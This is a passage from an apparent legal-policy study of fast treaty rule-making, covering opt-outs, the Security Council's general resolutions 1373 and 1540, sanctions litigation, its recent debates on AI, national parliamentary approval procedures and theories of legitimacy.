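Opt-outs also do limited harm when a rule benefits the states that follow it, whatever other states do. A country that improves its disease laboratories finds outbreaks sooner, even if its neighbour has rejected the amendments to the health regulations. The neighbour is still bound by the older text, so other states lose only what the amendments would have added. Such a rule does not need a threshold at which objections cancel it for everyone, and the health regulations do not have one.

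When a rule limits the use of a shared resource, one large user that opts out can undo what the others save. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a total catch of 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut for 1995 and gave the European Union about 3,400 tonnes of it. The EU objected in time, as the rules allowed, and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If every party had caught its full quota, the total would have reached 42,230 tonnes, 56 percent over the limit. The fishing dispute between Canada and Spain escalated over the EU's opt-out, and that March Canada seized a Spanish trawler in international waters.

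The tonnage threshold in the shipping treaties gives some protection against this. If states with half of the world's fleet object, the rule binds nobody, so the remaining states don't have to bear its costs alone. But a limit can become useless long before half of the activity is exempt. Suppose the parties to a treaty release 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and agree to halve that amount. If small states that together release 40 tonnes opt out, the total falls to 520 tonnes. If instead one state that releases 400 tonnes opts out, the total falls only to 700, and some of the others may then decide that their own cuts are not worth making. A treaty for such a problem could cancel the limit when states responsible for, say, a quarter of releases object, but this would give any state of that size a veto.

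Large states that cannot opt out of a limit can still escape it if they are free to leave the treaty. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and its rules let members opt out by objecting. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially, but the opt-out kept it in the commission. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, spent three decades trying to change the ban, and left in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

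## Security Council resolutions that legislate for every state

A government can opt out of a whaling ban by objecting to it or leaving the commission, but it cannot opt out of a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The Council usually deals with particular wars and crises. In 2001 and 2004, however, it gave every country general duties of the kind that states normally accept by treaty.

### How fifteen states bind the rest

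China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. All UN members agree in the Charter that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace (Article 24) and that they will carry out its decisions (Article 25).

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. It must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as sanctions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. According to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, the Article 39 finding is more political than legal and leaves the members a lot of freedom. In 2014, for example, the Council found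 that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to the peace.

A Security Council decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against it but not by abstaining. The five permanent members and four elected ones can therefore bind all 193 UN members without each state ratifying the decision. Article 103 of the Charter also gives members' Charter duties priority over conflicting duties in any other treaty.

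### Terrorist funding, 2001

In December 1999, the General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. By September 2001 it had four, from Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan.

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* at a meeting that lasted about five minutes. It invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter and opens its list of duties with the words "Decides that all States shall". Every state had to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts and had to freeze the funds of people who commit them, core duties taken from the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention. States also had to deny terrorists safe haven, control their borders and help one another with investigations.

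The Council copied only part of the convention, leaving out the definition of the acts whose funding the convention bans and the guarantee of fair treatment for suspects. Governments had argued for decades about how to define terrorism, so leaving out the definition made a quick agreement much easier. The omission also let each government decide whom to call a terrorist, and UN human rights experts later complained that some governments had used broad terrorism laws against peaceful critics.

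A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors how states carry out the resolution. States had 90 days to report what they had done, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Every UN member eventually sent a first report. The committee can ask a state further questions but cannot punish it. Since 2004 it has had a staff of experts who visit countries that agree to receive them.

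The resolution also urged states to join the terrorism treaties that already existed. According to a UN note on *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001)*, membership of these twelve treaties was then low, and it rose because of both the resolution and the attention that followed the attacks. The financing convention entered into force in April 2002 and now has about 190 parties. Nobody can say how many states would have joined without the resolution, because the attacks alone gave governments a strong reason to join.

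Laws against terrorist financing are now nearly universal, but many countries still struggle to freeze money quickly. Helfer, who treats counter-terrorism as a stag hunt, would expect states to cooperate once they trust one another's controls, but laws alone provide only some of that trust.

### Weapons of mass destruction, 2004

The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal mostly with what governments do. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution to keep such weapons from private groups. The case for a resolution grew stronger in February 2004, when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries.

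The permanent members negotiated among themselves for months before they gave the elected members a draft. About fifty governments spoke at the Council's open debate on 22 April 2004. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously six days later, seven months after Bush's request.

Several governments objected that the Council is not a legislature. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative enough to make law for the world. India said that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Both countries had nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they also had reason to fear that the resolution would impose that treaty's duties on them anyway. Supporters answered that negotiating a new treaty would take years and that the danger was too urgent to wait that long.

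The sponsors made several concessions:

- The resolution does not change anyone's rights or duties under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the bodies that monitor them.
- The sponsors removed a reference to intercepting shipments, which China opposed.
- States may pass the required laws according to their national procedures.
- The monitoring committee would exist for no more than two years.

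Pakistan then voted in favour. The resolution requires every state to ban private groups from making, acquiring or using these weapons, and to guard the materials, keep proper records of them and control their export.

States were slower to report than they had been in 2001. The deadline was October 2004, but by April 2006 only 129 of the 191 UN members had sent a first report. By 2022, 185 of 193 had done so. These figures don't measure whether border guards can recognise a shipment of dangerous materials. In its reviews, the committee has found larger gaps in the rules on biological materials than in those on nuclear and chemical ones.

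The time limit on the committee had little effect because the Council kept renewing its mandate, which now runs until November 2032, 28 years after the resolution. The resolution set no end date for the states' duties.

### Whether the Council may legislate

In the 1990s, the Council took on many new tasks, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and governing territories. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that until 2001 each of these tasks was tied to a conflict in a particular place. In 2001, Resolution 1373 created general duties and named no country. Some lawyers began to call the Council a world legislator. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) describes this claim as revolutionary because the accepted view had long been that no international legislature existed.

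Defenders of these resolutions rely on the text of the Charter. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one country or one incident, and Article 41 lists measures the Council may order only as examples. A group that raises money in one country and spends it in another can move to wherever the law is weakest, so an order addressed to a single government would have little effect. Defenders can also point out that states raised few objections when the Council adopted Resolution 1373, and that all of them reported to its committee.

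Critics answer that Chapter VII is for emergencies. Sanctions against a country are supposed to end when the threat ends, but terrorism has no obvious end, so a duty to combat it can last indefinitely. The Charter gives the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, the job of encouraging the development of international law, and even the Assembly can only make recommendations. If the Council can declare any lasting problem a threat to the peace and then make permanent rules about it, it can make rules in almost any area of international law.

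The Charter's wording supports those who defend these resolutions, but it weakens their argument that states consented in advance by joining the UN, because no state could have worked out when it joined what "threat to the peace" might come to cover. Rules with no end date are also hard to repeal, because the Council needs a new decision to cancel them and any permanent member can veto it. An expiry date on the duties themselves would solve this, because the Council would have to vote again to keep them.

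Austria began a project on the question in 2004, when its UN mission and New York University held the panel that Chesterman (2004) describes in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* The project's final report in 2008 recommended that the Council make general rules only through an open process with wide participation and some means of review. The debate on Resolution 1540 partly met this standard, but the permanent members had already settled most of the text.

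### Sanctions lists and the courts

The Council also orders sanctions against named people, and courts have resisted this. In October 2001, one of its committees put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda, which required every state to freeze his assets. He had no hearing, did not see the evidence and could not appeal to any UN court.

Kadi challenged the European Union regulation that froze his funds. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the regulation violated his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The court ruled only on how the EU had carried out the Security Council's resolution, not on the resolution itself. But for European governments, obeying the court could mean disobeying the Security Council. The EU gave Kadi a short summary of the reasons for listing him and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in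 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013.

Youssef Nada's listing meant that he could hardly leave his town for years. He lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory, and Switzerland applied the UN travel ban to him. The restrictions continued even after Swiss investigators had closed their case against him. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated his rights.

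The Council changed its procedures while these cases were going on. In 2006 it created an office to receive requests for removal from its lists, and in 2008 it began publishing summaries of its reasons for listing. In 2009 it created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after the Ombudsperson reviewed his request.

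These reforms are substantial, but the Ombudsperson is not a court and covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The cases concerned individual sanctions, so they do not settle whether the Council may make general rules. But they show that the Council depends on national and regional institutions to apply its decisions, and that those institutions may insist on protections the Council left out.

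### What the speed costs

The financing convention entered into force 28 months after its adoption, and then it bound only the states that had joined. Resolution 1373 bound 189 states on the day it was adopted, although 174 of them had no vote on it. Africa's 54 countries share three elected seats on the Council today and have no permanent seat.

The permanent members cannot pass a resolution alone, and seven of the ten elected members can stop one by withholding their votes. The main inequality is that a permanent member can veto any new rule, while other states can be bound by rules they oppose. The open debate of 2004 gave other governments a chance to influence the text, but their bargaining power came mainly from the fact that the resolution would not work unless they carried it out.

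### The Council and artificial intelligence

The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023. By late November 2026 it had discussed AI many times but had made no binding rules on it. In October 2024 it agreed on a statement about science and security that created no legal duties. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

In September 2026, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to share best practices, while China called for stronger regulatory frameworks (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems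 grow more powerful*).

An informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that six days later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and for independent oversight. Governments outside the Council are divided too. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

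The main obstacle to a Council resolution on AI is that the United States and China lead the development of AI and each has a veto. The Charter is less of an obstacle, because the Council could call a dangerous use of AI a threat to the peace. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 were aimed at private groups and asked the permanent members to give up little, but a limit on advanced AI systems would apply first to American and Chinese companies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a dedicated AI body, and expects those developing military AI to resist rules on it. Russia has questioned whether the Council should take up AI as a general theme at all.

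A narrower rule would have a better chance of adoption. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban private groups from making such weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution would add more if it required governments to test AI models for this danger, but that duty would again fall mainly on two countries that can veto the resolution.

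If the United States and China agreed, the Council could act within days, as it did in 2001. Other governments would probably object, as they did in 2004, and with good reason, since the two leading AI powers could write rules for everyone else and then veto any attempt to change them. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned that the Council should not act as "a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive process.

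## What national constitutions allow

Faster treaty procedures raise a more general problem for national law than the Kadi and Nada rulings did. A legislature approves a treaty once, and the country's obligations then grow without another vote. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot cite its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But its courts may still refuse to enforce a rule that its legislature never passed, so a government can have obligations to other states that it has no power to enforce at home.

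### Methyl bromide in an American court

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on a dispute about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. A 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses", in amounts that the parties would decide at later meetings. Both sides in the case agreed that these later decisions were not adjustments.

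The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and agreed at an extra meeting in March 2004. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports and 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that each country should apply two conditions from an earlier decision. Users had to take every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their need for methyl bromide, and a country could allow new production only if its stocks were insufficient.

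The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes and also let users without a critical need draw on the stocks. It did not publish the size of the stocks, but the evidence suggested they were at least as large as the whole 2005 allowance. If so, applying the conditions strictly might have left no need for new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would lead to more than 10 deaths, 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer and 700 cataracts.

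The court ruled that the parties' decisions were not law under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph reasoned that the Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions. The later decisions filled gaps in the Protocol's text rather than interpreting unclear wording. He wrote that if the United States, France and Germany made a treaty to save fuel and later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think the later agreement had changed American law. The other governments also seemed to treat the matter as political, since they set the exemptions for 2006 without criticising the EPA's rule or starting the Protocol's non-compliance procedure.

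The judges had a constitutional reason to prefer this interpretation. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided ruling on whether this would be constitutional by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

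The Protocol bans all production and consumption of methyl bromide except what the parties permit. If the parties' decisions have no force in American courts, as the ruling held, it is hard to see why a court would hold the EPA to the 8,942-tonne limit either. The judges did not have to decide this because the EPA had stayed within the limit.

Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was narrow and did not settle whether the judgments of international tribunals bind the United States. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts. *Medellín* did not concern rules that a treaty's parties make together.

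### How Congress approved adjustments in advance

Adjustments have a firmer basis in American law. Congress wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the U.S. Code (2013) defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto", but amendments only once they have entered into force. If the parties bring a phase-out forward, the Act requires the EPA to set a faster schedule after public comment. If the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter provision applies.

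A decision by the parties therefore does not change what an American company may do until the EPA issues a rule, which the company can challenge in court. This removes much of the constitutional doubt, because the new limit gets its legal force from a statute that both houses of Congress passed and the president signed, and that Congress can repeal. The Senate had also approved the Protocol in 1988 with the adjustment procedure in its text.

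The statute does not settle whether Congress can tell an agency to enforce limits that foreign governments will later help set. American courts have usually let Congress leave details to an agency if Congress supplies a guiding principle, and the Protocol's restrictions on adjustments arguably provide one. But a meeting of nearly two hundred governments, unlike an American agency, does not answer to the president and Congress. The D.C. Circuit noted a significant debate among scholars over whether Congress may assign lawmaking to international bodies, but did not try to resolve it.

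Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. In 1998, it told the EPA to end production on a schedule no stricter than the one in the Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later moved the deadline from 2005 to 2003, the United States would have been bound by the earlier date under the treaty, but this clause would probably have stopped the EPA from enforcing it. Congress would have had to pass another law, delaying the adjustment in the country that had asked for thousands of tonnes in exemptions.

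### Germany's approved programme

Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal statute for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern subjects of federal legislation. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) that extending this requirement to other acts of foreign policy would intrude on the government's own powers.

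The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) applied the same approach to NATO. In April 1999, the alliance's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept that provided for "crisis response operations", which could take place without an attack on a member. The German government did not ask the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to pass a statute. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the leaders had in effect amended the NATO treaty.

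The court accepted that the new operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks, but ruled that the leaders had not meant to amend the treaty and that most of their text was too general to create obligations. The statute approving a treaty also approves what the court called an integration programme. The government may develop the treaty within that programme, but may not go beyond it or turn the alliance away from keeping the peace. The court will find a violation only if a change infringes the treaty's "essential structural decisions", so the government has considerable freedom to develop the treaty.

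The judges admitted that a treaty's content could change gradually in this way, and listed the ways parliament could resist. Members can question ministers, control the budget, pass resolutions and take the government to court. The Bundestag must also approve each deployment of German troops, so it could keep Germany out of any particular crisis operation. This makes the ruling easier to accept when applied to a military alliance than to a treaty on chemicals, where a new limit may bind Germany without a further German decision.

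In *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, the German legal scholar Heiko Sauer (2002) wrote that the court had followed its established case law and avoided political trouble. He considered the judgment a missed chance to strengthen parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected a later claim, over Afghanistan, that NATO had gone beyond its approved programme.

German approval of a treaty can also give later decisions more effect in national law than American ratification did in the methyl bromide case. In the 2001 judgment, the court explained that the approving statute contains an order to carry out in Germany decisions taken on the basis of the treaty. That order would presumably cover an adjustment made under a clause the Bundestag had approved.

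### Approval by silence in the Netherlands

The Dutch constitution allows parliament to approve a treaty by doing nothing. BIICL and CIL's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands* (2012) gives the rules in translation. Once the government submits a treaty, one-fifth of the members of either house (30 of 150 in the lower house or 15 of 75 in the senate) can demand an express vote within thirty days. If they don't, the treaty is approved. A treaty that conflicts with the constitution always needs an express vote, with two-thirds in favour.

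A treaty that only carries out an approved treaty needs no parliamentary approval, but the government must announce it beforehand, and here too one-fifth of either house can insist on approval within thirty days. Changes to an annex that implements an approved treaty are also exempt, unless parliament reserved the right to approve such changes in the statute approving the treaty.

The Dutch government normally uses silent approval, according to its reply in the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026). It asks for an express vote if a treaty needs new legislation or is likely to cause debate. Ministers must also send parliament a regular list of treaties under negotiation, so members can learn of a text before it is finished. Since 2017, under the Staatsblad's *Rijkswet van 21 april 2017* (2017), ministers have also had to point out treaty provisions that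 bind everyone directly.

Dutch courts give unusual force to treaties and to decisions by international institutions. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, provisions whose content can bind everyone take effect after publication and override conflicting statutes. A Dutch court might have been more likely than an American one to enforce the conditions on methyl bromide, if the judges found their wording firm enough.

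In an emergency, the government can bind the country first and seek approval afterwards. It must reserve the right to end the treaty if parliament refuses, and then end it as soon as the law allows. This causes no delay at the start, but it gives parliament much less control if leaving the treaty takes a year.

### The British exclusion

The United Kingdom also treats silence as approval. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 days on which both Houses sit, and may ratify it if neither House objects. The House of Commons can block ratification for another 21 sitting days each time ministers try again. If only the House of Lords objects, a minister just has to explain why the government still wants to ratify. Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, but must then tell Parliament why.

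The Act does not cover a "regulation, rule, measure, decision or similar instrument" made under a treaty, unless it amends or replaces the treaty. It would therefore not cover the methyl bromide decisions. An adjustment is harder to classify. It changes figures in the Protocol's text, so a lawyer could argue that it amends the treaty.

That argument would probably not help Parliament much. The Act restricts ratification, which it defines as delivering a formal document, such as an instrument of acceptance or a notice that national procedures are complete. An adjustment binds the country without any such document, and so does a rule that takes effect by silence. Parliament therefore cannot use the Act to object when governments have removed the ratification step. Treaties do not by themselves change British law, so Parliament can still refuse to pass any legislation that a new rule requires,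 but refusing would leave the country in breach of the treaty.

### Settling the EU's position before a vote

The European Union exercises control before a treaty body decides. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission proposes the EU's position and the Council of the EU decides it when a body set up by an international agreement is about to adopt acts with legal effects. The procedure does not cover changes to the agreement's institutional framework, such as new voting rules.

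In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice applied the Article 218(9) procedure to recommendations from an international wine organisation that the EU had not joined. The recommendations had legal effects because EU legislation relied on them. The procedure can therefore apply to standards that are not binding internationally but become binding through EU law.

The European Parliament has a right to full and immediate information but no vote on the position, so the procedure protects governments better than it protects elected members. The procedure also limits what negotiators can concede. If the Council authorises a cut of 40 percent and the other parties move towards 50 percent, the EU's representatives may have to ask for new instructions during the meeting. A wider mandate avoids that delay but leaves more of the decision to the negotiators.

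### The health amendments before the deadline

The 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations tested several of these constitutional systems. For most countries, the changes counted as accepted if the government had not objected by 19 July 2025.

| Country | Step | Date | Days before or after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | The lower house votes down a motion against the changes | 9 July 2025 | 10 before |
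| United Kingdom | A minister tells Parliament that the government has accepted them | 14 July 2025 | 5 before |
| Germany | The cabinet adopts a bill to approve them | 16 July 2025 | 3 before |
| Germany | The Bundestag passes the bill | 6 November 2025 | 110 after |
| Germany | The Bundesrat, which represents the states, consents | 19 December 2025 | 153 after |

The Austrian vote came in time to influence the government. Nationalrat (2025) shows that a majority rejected a motion to oppose the changes, brought by the opposition politician Gerhard Kaniak and his colleagues. Rejecting the motion did not amount to approving the changes.

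In Britain, a junior health minister told Parliament in a written statement that the government had accepted the changes (Dalton, 2025). Members could criticise the decision, but the 2010 Act gave them no vote to block it.

German law required much more. In 2007, parliament passed a statute that approved the health regulations and let the government put technical changes into effect without a further statute. According to Pfeil (2025), a lawyer who sent the Bundestag a written opinion, the 2024 changes went too far for the government to use this power. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (2025), a report by its health committee, records that the changes still needed a statute to take effect in Germany after they had entered into force internationally.

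The order of these steps weakened parliament's vote. If a government lets the deadline pass without objecting, its parliament can still keep the changes out of national law by refusing them later, but it cannot cancel the country's duties to other countries. The German parliament could have voted earlier. The cabinet adopted the bill on 16 July, 300 days after the World Health Organization notified governments, as shown in the health minister's letter, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024* (Warken, 2025). The remaining steps took 156 days and ended with the consent recorded in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025).

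A bill adopted by mid-February 2025 could therefore have passed before the deadline, but Germany was in the middle of an early election. Under the previous rules, governments would have had until March 2026 to object, and both German chambers would have voted three months before then. The shorter deadline saved the other countries time, but it made German approval depend on the timing of an election.

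The Netherlands had kept the longer period by rejecting the 2022 amendment that shortened it. In December 2024, its health minister confirmed in written answers to the lower house that the newer changes did not yet bind the country (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2024). The same month, the government sent parliament a letter with its view of an EU Council decision on those changes (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief inzake Kabinetsappreciatie Raadsbesluit wijzigingen Internationale Gezondheidsregeling (IHR, 2005)*, 2024). Members therefore had information well before any deadline.

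The shorter period was controversial when the Tweede Kamer debated its approval in December 2025 (*Goedkeuring aangenomen wijzigingen van de Internationale Gezondheidsregeling*, 2025). One member said it was factually wrong that parliament would lose its chance to intervene, because it could still discuss every change. Ms Van Meetelen of the PVV, a right-wing party, disagreed and wanted parliament to keep the time it had. Both had a point, because parliament can easily hold a debate within ten months, but that may not be enough time to pass a statute.

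Dutch approval of the 2022 amendment was slow. On 21 April 2026, almost four years after the World Health Assembly adopted it, the government was still answering senators' questions about it, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). The thirty-day procedure saves time only when the government uses it and too few members object.

### What each safeguard costs in time

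A treaty that follows the Montreal Protocol's timetable would leave six months between a proposal and the meeting that considers it, and another six before the new limit binds. Countries could fit national safeguards into that year in several ways.

| Safeguard | What legislators can still do | Delay for each new limit |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that accepts future limits | Repeal the statute | None |
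| A statute that accepts only limits set by a fixed date | Keep later limits out of national law | However long a new statute takes |
| Automatic notice of proposals | Press the government before the meeting | None, if the notice comes early |
| A minority's right to demand a vote | Make the government win a majority | Thirty days under the Dutch rule, or months if members demand a vote |
| An expiry date on the approval | Let the approval lapse | None until renewal is due |

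A statute that accepts future limits lets a country apply them fastest, but repealing it is a clumsy way to stop a single limit and does not cancel the international duty. Legislators can reduce the risk of an unwanted limit by approving only a narrow range. If a statute accepts any cap between 5 and 10 tonnes, the government can carry out a cut to 6 tonnes at once but must return to parliament before it supports a cut to 3.

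Automatic notice takes almost no effort if parliament receives the proposal when the government does. A report after the meeting is of little use under a treaty without opt-outs. If ministers forwarded each proposal immediately, legislators would have about six months to respond. That is easily enough for the Dutch thirty days and, in most years, for the 21 British sitting days. The German bill took a little over five months, so there would be time for a full statute only if the government acted almost at once.

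A right to object after the decision works only if the treaty allows objections, as the health regulations do. A parliament could then require the government to object to any change it has not yet approved. This protects parliament's vote, but if many countries did it, changes would have to wait for ratifications, like ordinary amendments. Letting one-fifth of the members demand a vote, as in the Netherlands, is a reasonable compromise because routine updates go through without one. However, a determined minority can still slow down every change.

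An expiry date on parliament's approval does not delay individual limits, but it has to fit the treaty's rules on withdrawal. Suppose the approval ends on 1 January 2040 and withdrawal takes a year. If members refuse to renew it in December 2039, the country will be bound for almost all of 2040 by duties that its government may have no legal power to carry out. Parliament should therefore vote on renewal before January 2039.

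## Whether fast rule-making is accepted as legitimate

Parliamentary approval and favourable court rulings do not settle whether a treaty procedure is a fair way to make rules or whether people accept it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes these questions as two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. People may dislike a body with fair procedures because governments blame it for their own decisions, or like a secretive one because they do not know what it does.

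On their account, the right to rule gives people a reason to comply with a rule, or at least not to obstruct it, even if they dislike what it requires. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks is silly. Fast procedures depend on such reasons more than ordinary amendments do, because ordinary amendments bind only states that have accepted them. A binding vote would save little time if every government then decided for itself whether each new limit deserved obedience.

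It is less certain whether belief in legitimacy makes people obey. The American international lawyer Daniel Bodansky cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggesting that it does, but he also cites a critique of attempts to prove the connection (*The Legitimacy of International Governance*, 1999).

### By the people and for the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the distinction between input and output legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he explains that a decision has input legitimacy if people should obey it because it expresses what they want, and output legitimacy if they should obey it because it deals with a problem they could not solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

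Consensus gives a rule strong input legitimacy, since a state that agreed to the rule can hardly claim to be wronged by it. But the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution. Majority voting solves more problems, but Scharpf thinks it is harder to justify on input grounds than people often assume. The minority has good reason to accept defeat only if the majority takes its welfare into account, which requires some sense of belonging to the same community. Voters who lose a national election may trust the majority to do this, but a government has less reason to when a hundred others outvote it on a chemical its farmers depend on.

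The legitimacy of voting among states therefore has to depend more on its results. But in Scharpf's account, output legitimacy also requires protection against majorities that abuse their power. Suppose a treaty meeting halved the world's use of a chemical by making three poor countries bear the whole cost. The decision would be effective, but those countries could fairly say it had not served the common interest. The Montreal Protocol's fund and double majority give states some protection against such decisions.

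Decisions that a country makes alone can also lack input legitimacy. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, although French voters had no say in them. A government that vetoes a pollution limit also affects the air that people in other countries breathe. Requiring every state's consent protects each government from being bound by rules it hasn't accepted, but it does not give everyone affected a say.

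In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), Scharpf argues that the European Union has mostly avoided legitimacy problems because its policies rest on broad agreement among governments. He thought such agreement unlikely on several new problems that member states also could not handle alone. The adjustments to the Montreal Protocol look much like the EU policies that rest on broad agreement. Their acceptance may owe more to the consensus at each meeting than to the clause that allows a vote.

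### Why a state's consent may not be enough

By 1999, lawyers had mostly asked which environmental standards the world needed and how to make them effective. Bodansky warned that year that legitimacy would probably become a central issue as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies, because the process did not seem democratic enough.

Bodansky distinguishes general consent to a way of making rules from specific consent to a particular rule. Amendments that bind every party that does not object rest mainly on general consent. Under the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, for example, the parties can vote to add a species to the list that bans commercial trade in it, without each party's agreement. A party can opt out, but its executive usually decides whether to do so, so a new standard can take effect without the legislature's explicit consent. Bodansky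 concludes that state consent is not a sufficient basis for legitimacy, even though the procedure is lawful.

He also quotes the lawyer Jonathan Wiener's warning that coercive rules are like the hare in the fable, faster than the tortoise of voluntary agreement but more likely to stray. In *Legitimacy*, Bodansky (2008) later asked whether a majority of the Montreal Protocol's parties should be able to compel dissenting states to cut their use of chemicals. The other grounds he considers for such authority are democracy; participation and transparency; and expertise and effectiveness.

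Buchanan and Keohane are more critical of state consent. They argue that many governments systematically violate their citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. They reject the objection that weak states need this protection, because weak states are a majority in international bodies and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies. This argument is convincing for a meeting where every state has a vote, but much less so for the Security Council.

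They also reject the idea that a global institution must be a democracy in which everyone has an equal say. No worldwide political community exists that could run one, and many of the states that would make it up are undemocratic. Their alternative, which they call the Complex Standard, asks for the following:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution, although a few may stay out.
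- The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative clearly exceeds, and broadly keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- It provides reliable information, gives public reasons for its more controversial policies, and lets outsiders challenge its goals and the standards by which others judge it.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more fully it meets the substantive conditions. It might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if the alternative is very bad and it is able and willing to correct the fault. This helps defend a rule that governments make quickly in a crisis, but only if they intend to revisit it.

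Openness matters partly because outsiders know less than insiders. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The refusal alone can make a buyer suspicious. But openness can also slow an agreement. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist David Stasavage's argument that negotiators take tougher positions in public, which makes talks more likely to fail. One compromise would be to negotiate in private but publish the reasons and objections before states become bound.

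### What people say in surveys

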